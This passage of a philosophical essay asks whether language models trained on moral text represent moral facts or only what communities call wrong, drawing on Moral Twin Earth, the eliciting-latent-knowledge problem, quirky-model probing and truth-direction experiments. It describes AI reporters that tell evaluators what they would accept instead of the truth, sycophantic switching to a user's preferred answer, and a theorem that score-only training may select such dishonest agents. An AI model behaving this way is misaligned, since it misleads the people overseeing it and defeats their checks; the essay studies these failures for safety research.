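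Suppose someone from C says that killing an innocent person to save several others is not wrong, and someone from D says it is. They seem to disagree, but on Boyd's theory they are talking about different properties and can both be right. Horgan and Timmons call such a theory chauvinistic, because it ties the meaning of a word too closely to the way one group happens to use it. In their 1996 version, the second community is Martian. Horgan and Timmons think that if humans and Martians met, learned each other's languages and began to trade, the two groups would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

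They suspect that the same problem arises among humans. Putnam's colleague Robert Nozick held that governments may not tax people to fund schools or welfare, even if poor children then grow up illiterate, and Putnam rejected this view. Both had thought their positions through and knew the relevant facts, so it seems unlikely that more reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their use of moral words, Boyd's theory implies that they meant different things by those words and so weren't really disagreeing.

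### Two models

Suppose we train one language model on the writings of C and another on those of D. Each model develops a "wrong" feature, a pattern in its activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes a text) that appears when the text describes an act the model's community would condemn. Both communities usually condemn theft and cruelty, so suppose they agree about 900 of every 1,000 acts. The two features will then have similar neighbours, such as guilt, blame and punishment, and will score high on a measure of representational similarity.

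That score does not show whether the two features stand for the same thing, because even identical representations can refer to different things. Suppose two more models were trained on texts that predate modern chemistry, one on texts from Earth and the other on texts from Putnam's Twin Earth. The texts could be identical word for word, and so could the trained networks, but "water" would refer to a different liquid in each. The texts from Moral Twin Earth differ from Earth's, but most people's first reaction is that "wrong" refers to the same thing in both, so perhaps different representations can also share a referent.

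On the causal theory, the feature in C's model stands for failing to produce the most happiness, and the feature in D's model stands for failing the test of a universal principle. This assumes that a model can take over the reference of the words it learns. Someone who asks both models whether it is wrong to kill one person to save several will get opposite answers, and both will be true.

This doesn't much help someone who has to decide what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, argues that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know everything about what is right in Earth's sense and what is right in the twin sense, and still have to choose which knowledge to act on.

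### Properties that attract reference

Some realists reply that the two words refer to the same property. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, credits Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson with identifying the flaw in the causal theory, which gives a community's environment too large a role in fixing what its moral words mean. Dunaway and McPherson favour reference magnetism, the view that some properties are easier to refer to than others, so a word can refer to one of the easier ones even when a different property fits its use slightly better.

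Invented scores show how this could work. Of 100 verdicts in C, 98 fit the happiness property and 90 fit the universal-principle property. In D the numbers are reversed. Suppose the universal-principle property is a magnet, which is worth 12 extra points.

| Community | Happiness property | Universal-principle property, with bonus | "Wrong" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 98 | 90 + 12 = 102 | Universal-principle property |
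| D | 90 | 98 + 12 = 110 | Universal-principle property |

Now the two communities really disagree, and C is mistaken wherever its verdicts depart from that property. With a bonus of only 5 points, C's word would refer to the happiness property again (98 against 95), so the attraction has to outweigh the difference in fit. If the happiness property had the 12-point bonus instead, both words would refer to it, and D would be mistaken.

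The features in the two models would then stand for the same property, but the bonus does not appear in either corpus, so a researcher with full access to both models could not tell from them which community had gone wrong. A network trained on C's writings has to predict C's verdicts, including the 10 in 100 that don't fit the universal-principle property, so training would push it towards what C actually thinks. This would happen even if magnets are simple properties, which networks might otherwise find because they tend to fit data in simple ways.

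*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) explains the stability of "wrong" by combining a theory of how to interpret speakers with assumptions about what is in fact right or wrong. To apply this explanation to the two models, an interpreter would already need some moral views.

### What more reasoning would do

Väyrynen thinks Boyd's theory never had the problem. Boyd requires that the causal links behind a word let its users learn more about what it refers to. So "good" refers to moral goodness only if at least some people are fairly good at finding out about goodness and their use of the word reflects this. The theory therefore makes a word's reference depend on how a community's beliefs would develop, as well as on how the community uses the word now.

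If further reasoning would make C and D converge, and not by luck, then the same property was probably regulating both words all along. Boyd interprets past disputes over slavery and the divine right of kings this way, and attributes the earlier differences to bias and self-interest. In such cases the causal theory fits the intuition that the two sides were talking about the same thing.

If the communities' beliefs would still differ even without bias, realism implies that at most one community is approaching the truth. Väyrynen argues that the communities must then differ in some important respect. Either "good" plays a different role in each, or one community began with too many false beliefs, or one uses less reliable methods. Perhaps one community has been competently investigating a different property, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness". The objection to Boyd requires it to be obvious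 that the two communities' words refer to the same thing, but this is no longer obvious once we clearly imagine any of these differences.

This is a good defence of Boyd, but it makes the two models harder to interpret, because what their features stand for now depends on where each community's reasoning would lead. A capable model of moral practice might predict whether C and D would come to agree. But Boyd's theory also requires the communities to start from roughly true beliefs and reason by roughly reliable methods, and we would need to know some moral truths already to check that they do.

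### Objections that do not depend on disagreement

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) argues that our reactions to the story are not evidence about meaning. Semantics is an empirical study of how people use their language, and competence in English does not include the ability to tell whether we could disagree with speakers of an imaginary language. If Dowell is right, the verdict that both models are correct may be surprising, but it does not refute the causal theory.

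Sinhababu accepts this for the sake of argument and offers a case about one person. You wake in an alien hospital after a spaceship crash. A nurse asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and you say it would be wrong. The nurse then explains that you come from a planet where aggregate happiness regulates the use of moral words and everyone approves of pushing, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement. Sinhababu thinks you need not conclude that pushing the man is right. But if you had learned instead that XYZ regulates the use of "water" on your planet, you would accept that water is XYZ.

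In a second, stronger case, suppose that sexism, racism and deference to the wealthy turn out to have been the strongest influences on how people used "right" throughout history, and that recent concern for everyone's happiness was a brief exception. The causal theory would then imply that sexism and racism are right. Hardly anyone who learned this history would accept that conclusion.

The same reasoning applies to inspecting a model. Even if researchers established exactly which natural property regulated the use of "wrong" in the training text, and found a feature in the model that tracked it perfectly, we could still sensibly ask whether acts with that property are wrong. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* raises a related objection to causal theories of what thoughts are about, which are closer to what we need for a model's internal states than theories of what words are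 about.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

So far we have assumed that a model can take over the reference of the words it learns. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* defends this for names and many general terms. Suppose Martha has lived cut off from the news and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who says that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha's only belief about Obama is false, but she can still ask who he is, because she has joined a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

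People normally join such a chain by intending to use a name as others do. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not joined it. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that training joins them to the chain instead, because it makes a model use words as they appear in its training text. The argument extends to words such as "gold" and "money", which refer to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples.

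Koch does not discuss moral words. For "wrong" to fit this pattern, it would have to refer to whatever kind of act certain sample acts belong to. That account is close to Boyd's theory, so Moral Twin Earth would be an objection to both.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that models' words have their usual meaning but thinks Koch's argument is needlessly controversial. Models do not use words exactly as people do, since they build vectors from statistics and cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. Green relies instead on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, an utterance that is sensitive to the grammar of a language. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, and the sentence will still be about dogs and be true or false. Dust that settled by chance in the shape of those letters would contain no words.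 Language models respond to grammar, so on this view their output consists of real words. The argument also covers words that do not name a kind of thing, such as "every" and "must". "Ought" probably belongs with these, which makes Green's argument the better one for moral language.

Both philosophers conclude that a model's words refer to what ours do, at least where ours refer to something. But this conclusion is only about the words in a model's output. Green can say something true about dogs without having any thought about dogs. Similarly, a model could produce a true sentence about wrongness while the internal feature behind it represented only what people say is wrong.

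Green also considers training text in which "Aristotle" sometimes means the philosopher and sometimes a shipping magnate. The name will be ambiguous in the model's output, and where context does not help, there may be no fact about which man it refers to. If the causal theory is right and different properties regulated Putnam's and Nozick's moral words, "wrong" would be ambiguous in the output of any model that learned from both writers.

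### "Wrong" in inverted commas

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that moral words serve mainly to guide choices, but noticed that people can use them without recommending or condemning anything. For example, a student who sees no harm in working on a Sunday may tell a friend visiting a strict village with them that it would be wrong to mow the lawn that day. The student means only that people there would call it wrong. Hare called this the "inverted commas" use, because the speaker could have put the word in quotation marks. The speaker is describing moral practice without taking a position on the moral facts.

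There is a good case that a predictor of text needs only this use. To predict what somebody will write next, it must represent what each kind of writer calls wrong, how strongly, and in reply to which arguments. An anthropologist could know the same things about a society while rejecting all its values. Even when a model predicts a sincere condemnation, it is predicting the writer's attitude and not expressing one of its own.

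The case against is that predicting moral judgments may require moral reasoning. The most reliable way to predict what a careful student will write after "17 × 24 =" is to multiply. Similarly, to predict how a thoughtful writer will judge a new kind of case, a model may have to work out what the writer's principles imply. While doing so, it reasons with moral concepts, and the fact that somebody holds those principles plays no part in the steps. This seems right, but a model can work out what C's principles imply and then what D's imply without treating either set as correct, just as a lawyer can with two countries' laws.

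The choice between these answers partly depends on what determines the content of an internal state. Landau and Keren argue that the convergence hypothesis does not explain this. They use a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse seen in poor light triggers the same brain state as a dog, we need a reason to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it correctly represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. Correlation cannot be that reason, because the state is correlated with both. Similarly, a "wrong" feature may be correlated with acts that are wrong, acts that people condemn, and passages in which a condemning word is likely to come next. If the feature responds to a harmless but unpopular act, whether that response is an error depends on which of these the feature represents.

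Landau and Keren suggest deciding what a state represents by looking at what it does for the system. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows such functions to come from learning as well as from evolution. In a model trained only to predict text, the "wrong" feature presumably survived training because it improved predictions of what people write. This favours the inverted-commas reading, on which the model makes no mistake when it represents an unpopular but harmless act as "wrong".

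On Shea's theory, what a state represents also depends on how other parts of the system use it. Developers usually train a text predictor further, with human feedback, to make it a helpful assistant. If the "wrong" feature then helps to determine which requests the assistant refuses, it has something like the practical role that makes the twins' "wrong" look like a moral word. On this view, the assistant's use of "wrong" may be more than an inverted-commas use. But the feature acquired that role because human raters approved of the results, and raters in C would have approved of different refusals from raters in D.

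### Where the gap between practice and fact closes

How much this matters depends on what wrongness is. The main theories differ on what a perfect model of moral practice would lack.

| Theory | What it is for an act to be wrong | What a perfect model of practice would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism about conventions | A society's norms forbid it | Nothing |
| Constructivism about idealised attitudes | People would condemn it under ideal conditions | Possibly the right choice of conditions |
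| Expressivism | Calling it wrong expresses an attitude | No fact, but perhaps the attitude |
| Error theory | No act is wrong | Nothing |
| Realism | It is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it | Possibly the knowledge of which acts are wrong |

According to a relativist about conventions, the models of C and D are both right, each about its own community. On this view, an individual can still be mistaken about what the local norms forbid, and a good model could correct the mistake. The drawback is that a reformer who says the norms themselves are wrong is mistaken by definition, unless the reformer is appealing to another society's norms or to deeper norms of the same society.

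Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, treat values as social objects, which exist only through the history of how people have used and disputed them. On their account, meaning consists of relations between experiences, so they don't need to ask what "fairness" refers to outside experience. They argue that the whole body of written text is a good model of society's shared meanings, and that a language model, because it approximates that text, grasps morality "in concept" before anyone tries to give it good values. They suggest that if a model judges that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend to spread fake news, we might, before correcting it, read the answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society.

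If values are social objects, the inverted-commas use of "wrong" leaves nothing out. But Pock and colleagues also call society unfair and unjust, and accept that this is a reason to correct models. They can reply that this criticism comes from within society, which they describe as permanently in conflict with itself. But then grasping morality in concept means representing both sides of every dispute, and they accept that people still need moral arguments to decide which values a model should have. They also note that cultures with strong oral traditions are largely missing from the text models are trained on.

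For constructivists, a model that can estimate what people would judge under better conditions may already represent the moral facts, unless choosing those conditions is itself a moral question. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a philosophy blog post, argues that conditions such as consistency are too weak to settle what is wrong, because people who start from different values can meet them and still disagree, as C and D might. A constructivist can accept this and say that what is wrong depends on the values a person or community starts from, which would make both models right again.

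Expressivists have the easiest explanation of the disagreement between C and D. On their view, calling an act wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval, and the two communities have opposed attitudes to the same act, whatever property regulates their words. There is then no property of wrongness for either model to represent or miss. A model can represent everyone's disapproval without disapproving of anything, which is the difference between Hare's two uses. Expressivists can still say that slavery was wrong when nearly everyone approved of it. They are then expressing their own disapproval of slavery, including slavery in societies that accept it, and not reporting something that a better model could have detected.

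Error theorists hold that people who make moral judgements are trying to describe facts that do not exist, so every sincere claim that an act is wrong is false. If they are right, a model that used "wrong" only to mean "what people call wrong" would make fewer false claims than the people it learned from.

Realists disagree about how much of the moral truth the models already contain. On Boyd's theory, if a community's word refers to wrongness, a model of that community may well represent wrongness itself, but we need some moral knowledge to establish that the word refers to it. A realist who accepts reference magnetism can say that the models of C and D both represent wrongness, and that at least one of them misrepresents it in about a tenth of cases.

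## The diamond in the vault: reporting the truth or what a person would believe

If a model represents both how things are and what people believe about them, anyone who asks it a question needs to know which one its answer reports. AI safety researchers have studied this problem for ordinary factual questions, where nobody doubts that there is a fact to report.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a plan that swaps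 the diamond for a convincing fake will look as good on camera as one that keeps the diamond safe.

Suppose a model predicts that a camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has tampered with the camera. The model must somehow represent the tampering. This is latent knowledge, which the model uses but does not output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a system to report it.

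### Two reporters with the same score

The simplest approach is to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label the right answers only in situations they understand, so the developers would train the reporter on those situations and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

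Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. For simplicity, they suppose that the predictor and the human viewer each use a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the viewer has a single variable for where the diamond is. A direct translator computes the value of the viewer's variable from the predictor's variables by searching the points for the diamond and checking whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude.

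| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | There | There | There |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens, badly | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera perfect fake footage | None (people would say "there") | Gone | There |

The training data contain only situations like those in the top three rows, where both reporters match every label, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. Adding situations like the one in the last row would favour the human simulator, because people would label them incorrectly. If 10 labels in 1,000 were wrong in this way, the direct translator would match 990 labels and the human simulator all 1,000.

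Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator must contain a model of how a person reasons, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. But the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, and could end up longer than the model of a person. Another is to have the person who planned the tampering label the result. A simulator could match those labels too, by predicting what the best-informed person would conclude. It would then fail only when the tampering relied on something no person understood.

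ARC also offered prizes for new ideas, and in one round it assessed 30 proposals and awarded $70,000 to eight people. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, a bad reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a human viewer would find plausible.

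The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure. Their counterexamples therefore do not show that training usually produces a human simulator.

### Models that answer for Alice and for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied the problem experimentally in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 23 + 14 = 47. He also thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

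The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. In Bob's prompts the two differ, so a probe that had learned to detect the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

Most of the probes went on reporting the correct answer. The researchers scored them by AUROC, on which 1 means that a classifier separates true from false perfectly and 0.5 is chance. They compared each score with a floor, set by a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts:

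share of gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

The probes worked best in the networks' middle layers. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead of the correct answer. This suggests that the models computed the correct answer even when they were about to give Bob's, and that a single network can represent two points of view on the same question.

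This result may not apply to moral questions. The models had learned arithmetic and geography from ordinary text before they learned Bob's mistakes, so they already had a representation of the correct answer. A model whose entire training text shared Bob's mistake might have no such representation. Mallen and colleagues also needed to know the right answers themselves to measure success, and they note that they could not have measured it on questions where human experts struggle.

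Quirky models have since become a standard test. *MechELK* (2026) uses them as one of three benchmarks for a new elicitation method, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on them by training a second persona inside a model to reveal what the model's usual answers leave out. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different kind of experiment, in which probes on two small models could separately read what a character in a story believed and what was true in the story.

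In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) traced how several models separate what a person believes from what is real. If the prompt says that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, a capable model answers "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. The researchers copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another to see which answers changed. They found that the model stores a colour in a general-purpose slot that doesn't mark whether the colour is believed or real. Changing the slot's contents changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief. A separate mechanism, located where the question appears, selects which of the two colours the model reports.

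So these models do not seem to store truths and opinions in separate places. Also, "reality" in this experiment was whatever the prompt presented as fact. A model could treat "The villagers thought it wrong to work on Sunday, but it wasn't" in the same way and store the writer's opinion as reality.

Role-play gives further evidence that a model's statements can change while its internal representations stay much the same. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. (Benjamin Sturgeon is not the philosopher who replied to Harman.) They tested false claims that people of the period believed, such as that light travels through an "aether". They scored the model's internal representations of these claims on a scale where 0 is its average for false statements and 1 is its average for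 true ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the claims' scores by only 0.05 in the larger model, which defended the claims 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62 per cent of the time.

More thorough training can therefore narrow the gap between a model's answers and the probe results. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. This would be a serious problem for moral claims, because a claim that most writers accept will appear often whether or not it is correct.

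### What the impossibility result proves

Methods that reward and penalise a model's answers without probing its internals face a limit, which Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables are an agent's decisions, and others are its utility, the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent has access to that variable's value when it decides.

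One example is a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine influences the measurements, but nobody measured it directly. A variable is observable for an agent if the diagram has an arrow from it to the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. The important variables for ELK are those that are latent for the developers. The developers cannot see them, so the reward cannot depend on them directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

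The diagram also lets Friedl and colleagues distinguish truth from honesty. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. If the agent observes o and answers that Y = y, the answer is honest when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′,

where P is the agent's own probability. A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman, on an occasion when the linesman happens to be mistaken, makes an honest call that is not truthful. The researchers prove that, under certain technical conditions, the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. This makes it look promising to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

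An evaluator has to decide which answers are true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward will copy those mistakes and so be dishonest.

The main theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose one agent always tries to give the answer most likely to be true, and another simulates the evaluator and tries to give the answer the evaluator would accept. During training these are the same answers, so both agents get the highest possible score. A training method that selects agents only by their score therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent, because it may produce the second one.

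This proof is short and depends mainly on the assumption that the method favours no solution over another. Real training does favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, and the penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered were attempts to create useful biases of this kind. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. It covers only feedback on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that also use a model's activations, and Friedl and colleagues recommend trying such methods.

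The researchers also make an assumption that is more important for moral questions. They assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question.

### Is wrongness like the diamond?

In the moral version of the vault, someone asks the reporter whether an act is wrong. The developers train it on acts they feel sure about, such as torturing an animal for fun. A human simulator would report what people would judge, while a direct translator would report whether the act is wrong according to the predictor's model of the world. For a realist, slavery in a society that accepts it is like the perfect fake footage, because people there would mislabel it.

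How well the comparison works depends on whether moral facts have effects. Railton and Boyd think they do, while Enoch thinks basic moral truths cause nothing.

| | The diamond | Moral facts with effects | Moral facts without effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact, whatever people believe? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could someone open the door and look? | Yes | Only to see whether a certain natural property is present | No |
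| Does the fact affect later observations? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it help to predict them? | Yes | Yes, but calling it "wrongness" adds nothing | No |

Opening the door settles whether the diamond is there because it does not depend on the footage or on what the viewer concluded from it. People who want to check a moral judgement can gather more facts, listen to objections and think again, but they end up with another judgement. Looking is fallible too, as a realist might point out, but someone who distrusts their eyes can weigh the diamond or scratch glass with it, and these tests would not all fail for the same reason. It is hard to name a moral test that would still work if everyone's moral sense were faulty in the same way.

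The diamond's location also has consequences. A thief may sell it, or the fake screen in front of the camera may tear. Christiano and colleagues treat such effects as one sign that a model knows something. They also ask whether the model's best output would have been different if the fact had been different, and whether some feature of its computation reduces its errors because it correlates with the fact.

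On Railton's view, moral facts could meet these conditions, but so could too many other things. As with the farmer's pig, people who disagree about which natural property makes an act wrong can use the same predictor. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that the predictor's model and the human's both reflect "some underlying reality", which makes translation between them possible. This assumption is uncontroversial for a diamond, but whether it holds for wrongness is part of what the two sides dispute.

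A reporter could faithfully report a model's own representation and still be reporting moral practice. Suppose the predictor has variables for the circumstances of an act and for what people think of it, but none for whether it is wrong. A reporter that has to say whether the act is wrong must use some variable, and the one that best fits the training labels is "people judge this to be wrong". The reporter would then read its answer directly from the predictor's model, as a direct translator does, and give the same answer as a human simulator. It would not leave anything out, because the predictor would contain no further moral knowledge.

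A realist can find a better model for moral translation in another of ARC's examples. People once blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people who still hold this belief are questioning an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it should say that there was no miasma, even if everyone thinks there was. Similarly, if one real property underlies most moral condemnation, a reporter could apply Boyd's theory of reference and call an act wrong whenever it has that property, whatever people say.

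The proposal would at least produce a reporter that can disagree with people. But several properties lead people to condemn an act, including harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and someone has to decide which of them count and which are more like the poisoner. The researchers say they would not accept the miasma case as a compelling test of ELK, because people's idea of miasma is too vague for an answer to be unambiguously wrong. They think deciding the right answer in that case is a job for philosophy, not machine learning.

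A reporter's answer can differ from people's moral judgment without revealing a moral fact they had missed. Suppose shoppers see nothing wrong with buying a brand of shirt because they don't know that the factory locks its workers in at night. A predictor trained on enough data might represent the locked doors. A human simulator would still report that buying the shirts is fine. A reporter that applied the shoppers' own standards to the predictor's facts would report that it is wrong, and the shoppers would probably agree once they heard about the doors. That correction would be valuable, but it requires only better knowledge of the circumstances. To test whether a model represents moral facts beyond people's moral practice, we would need a case in which people know all the relevant circumstances and still judge wrongly, and we would need to know that their judgment is wrong.

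The same difficulty would affect a moral version of the quirky models. Alice's answers to addition problems are correct whatever anyone thinks, but the experimenters would have to choose her answers about euthanasia, so a probe that recovered those answers from Bob's prompts would be recovering the experimenters' opinions. Researchers who train probes on ethical statements also rely on people's judgments for their labels.

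*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests training a model on judgements made under many levels of oversight, so that in use it can estimate what an ideal evaluator, better than any actual one, would say. In the vault, it is fairly clear that more cameras and more time to study the footage make oversight better. Moral evaluators can also be better or worse informed, but choosing between a pious judge and an impartial one is itself a moral question.

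Christiano and colleagues say that questions like "How good are the consequences of action A?" are well outside the narrow problem they are trying to solve with ELK. They would instead have people ask the AI only plain questions about possible futures, such as whether the people asking will be fed and safe. Each person would use the answers to choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually a slightly older version of themselves. That person would choose the next in the same way, and after many steps the AI would act on its prediction of what the last person would want.

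They admit that this process might not lead anywhere good, but point out that people who grow and change without AI take much the same risk. So even if ELK were solved, the moral verdicts in this plan would come from what people might eventually think, and the AI would supply the facts. Some constructivists could accept the final verdict as correct by definition, but realists would still have to ask whether it was right, and a direct translator that reported every ordinary fact perfectly would not settle that question.

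## Looking for ethical truth in a model's activations

Researchers who do not trust a model's moral answers can look at its activations instead. In 2026 several groups trained probes on moral statements or searched models for moral concepts, often with very high scores. These scores measure agreement with labels, so their value as evidence about moral facts depends on where the labels came from.

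### How a probe learns a direction

To train a probe that separates true statements from false ones, we run a large set of labelled statements through the model and record the activations at one layer. For each statement these form a vector h of several thousand numbers. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probe subtracts the average vector μ of the training statements, multiplies the result by a list of weights w, and converts the product into a probability:

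p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts only w, not the language model, until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If activations had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and h − μ = (1, 0.5), the product would be 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's vector lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

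If the probe also works on new statements, a simple calculation can recover the labels from the activations. The model must have done most of the computation needed to distinguish the labels, since a linear probe does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations. But the model may not use this information, and if several properties fit the labels equally well, we don't know which one the probe has learned.

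Poulis and colleagues give an example of the second problem. In the early layers of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly. On sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. It had probably learned something like whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only in sentences without "not". In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence.

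A moral probe could fail to distinguish wrongness from condemnation in the same way. Researchers can catch the mistake in the sentences about Paris because an atlas gives them the correct labels, but they have no comparable reference for the acts that people misjudge.

### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to include ethics in this kind of research. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models have one direction for truth or a different one for each subject. To find out, the researchers collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical.

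Each of the first four sets has about 1,200 statements, which a Gemini model generated and the researchers filtered by hand. For the ethical set, they took 4,000 short descriptions of behaviour from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral reasoning, and followed each with the reply "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". They recorded the model's activations on the reply, and the probe had to separate correct replies from incorrect ones.

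In Llama-3.3-70B, the main model tested, each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and the probes also transferred well among the five kinds. A probe trained only on facts about geography and science could therefore predict fairly reliably whether a moral verdict was labeled correct in the benchmark.

Two further sets tested lying. In the first, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had named a preferred answer. They counted it as sycophantic lying if the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely detected this lying, with scores of about 0.55.

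The second set separated truth from what the user expects. A prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, meaning it ranked a false statement above a true one about 72 per cent of the time.

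This low score, closer to 0 than to 1, suggests that the probe mainly picked up literal truth, with some influence from what the user expects. If the activations reflected only the user's expectations, the probe should have done well on ordinary statements, where people expect the truth. If they reflected only literal truth, training on reversed labels should have produced a score near 0. For facts, then, we can begin to distinguish a representation of what is true from one that a human simulator would use.

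A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, others that work for only one, and others in between. A probe trained on a single subject may miss a shared direction, so its failure to transfer does not show that none exists. Ying and colleagues also used the angle between two probes' directions to predict how well a probe trained on one subject would transfer to the other. The prediction was almost perfect (R² = 0.98) when they gave more weight to dimensions along which activations vary a lot, but much weaker (0.56) when they weighted all dimensions equally.

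To find the directions at each end of this range, the researchers trained a probe on all the sets, erased its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test of lying about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they could still find ones that worked well for a single subject but hardly better than chance for the rest. In a separate test, they erased all the linear information about one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own subject, but transferred to some subjects and failed on others.

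Finally, they tested whether adding each direction to a smaller Llama model's activations would change its answers to 1,024 factual questions. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one. Directions specific to one subject raised the log odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05, while the shared direction lowered the log odds by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shared direction may be a blend of the specific ones that is useful for detecting falsehoods but that the model itself does not rely on. All the questions were factual, so the experiment does not show whether any of these directions influences a model's moral verdicts.

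### What the ethical labels record

Ying and colleagues describe the true statements in their ethical set as "behaviors generally recognized as ethical", such as telling a jury the correct information. The labels therefore record common opinion about easy cases, and a score of 0.95 means that a probe can recover that opinion. Such labels were a reasonable choice for a study of lying, which needs statements that the model is likely to accept. But as a result, the set contains no cases where common opinion and moral truth diverge, or at least none that the labels identify.

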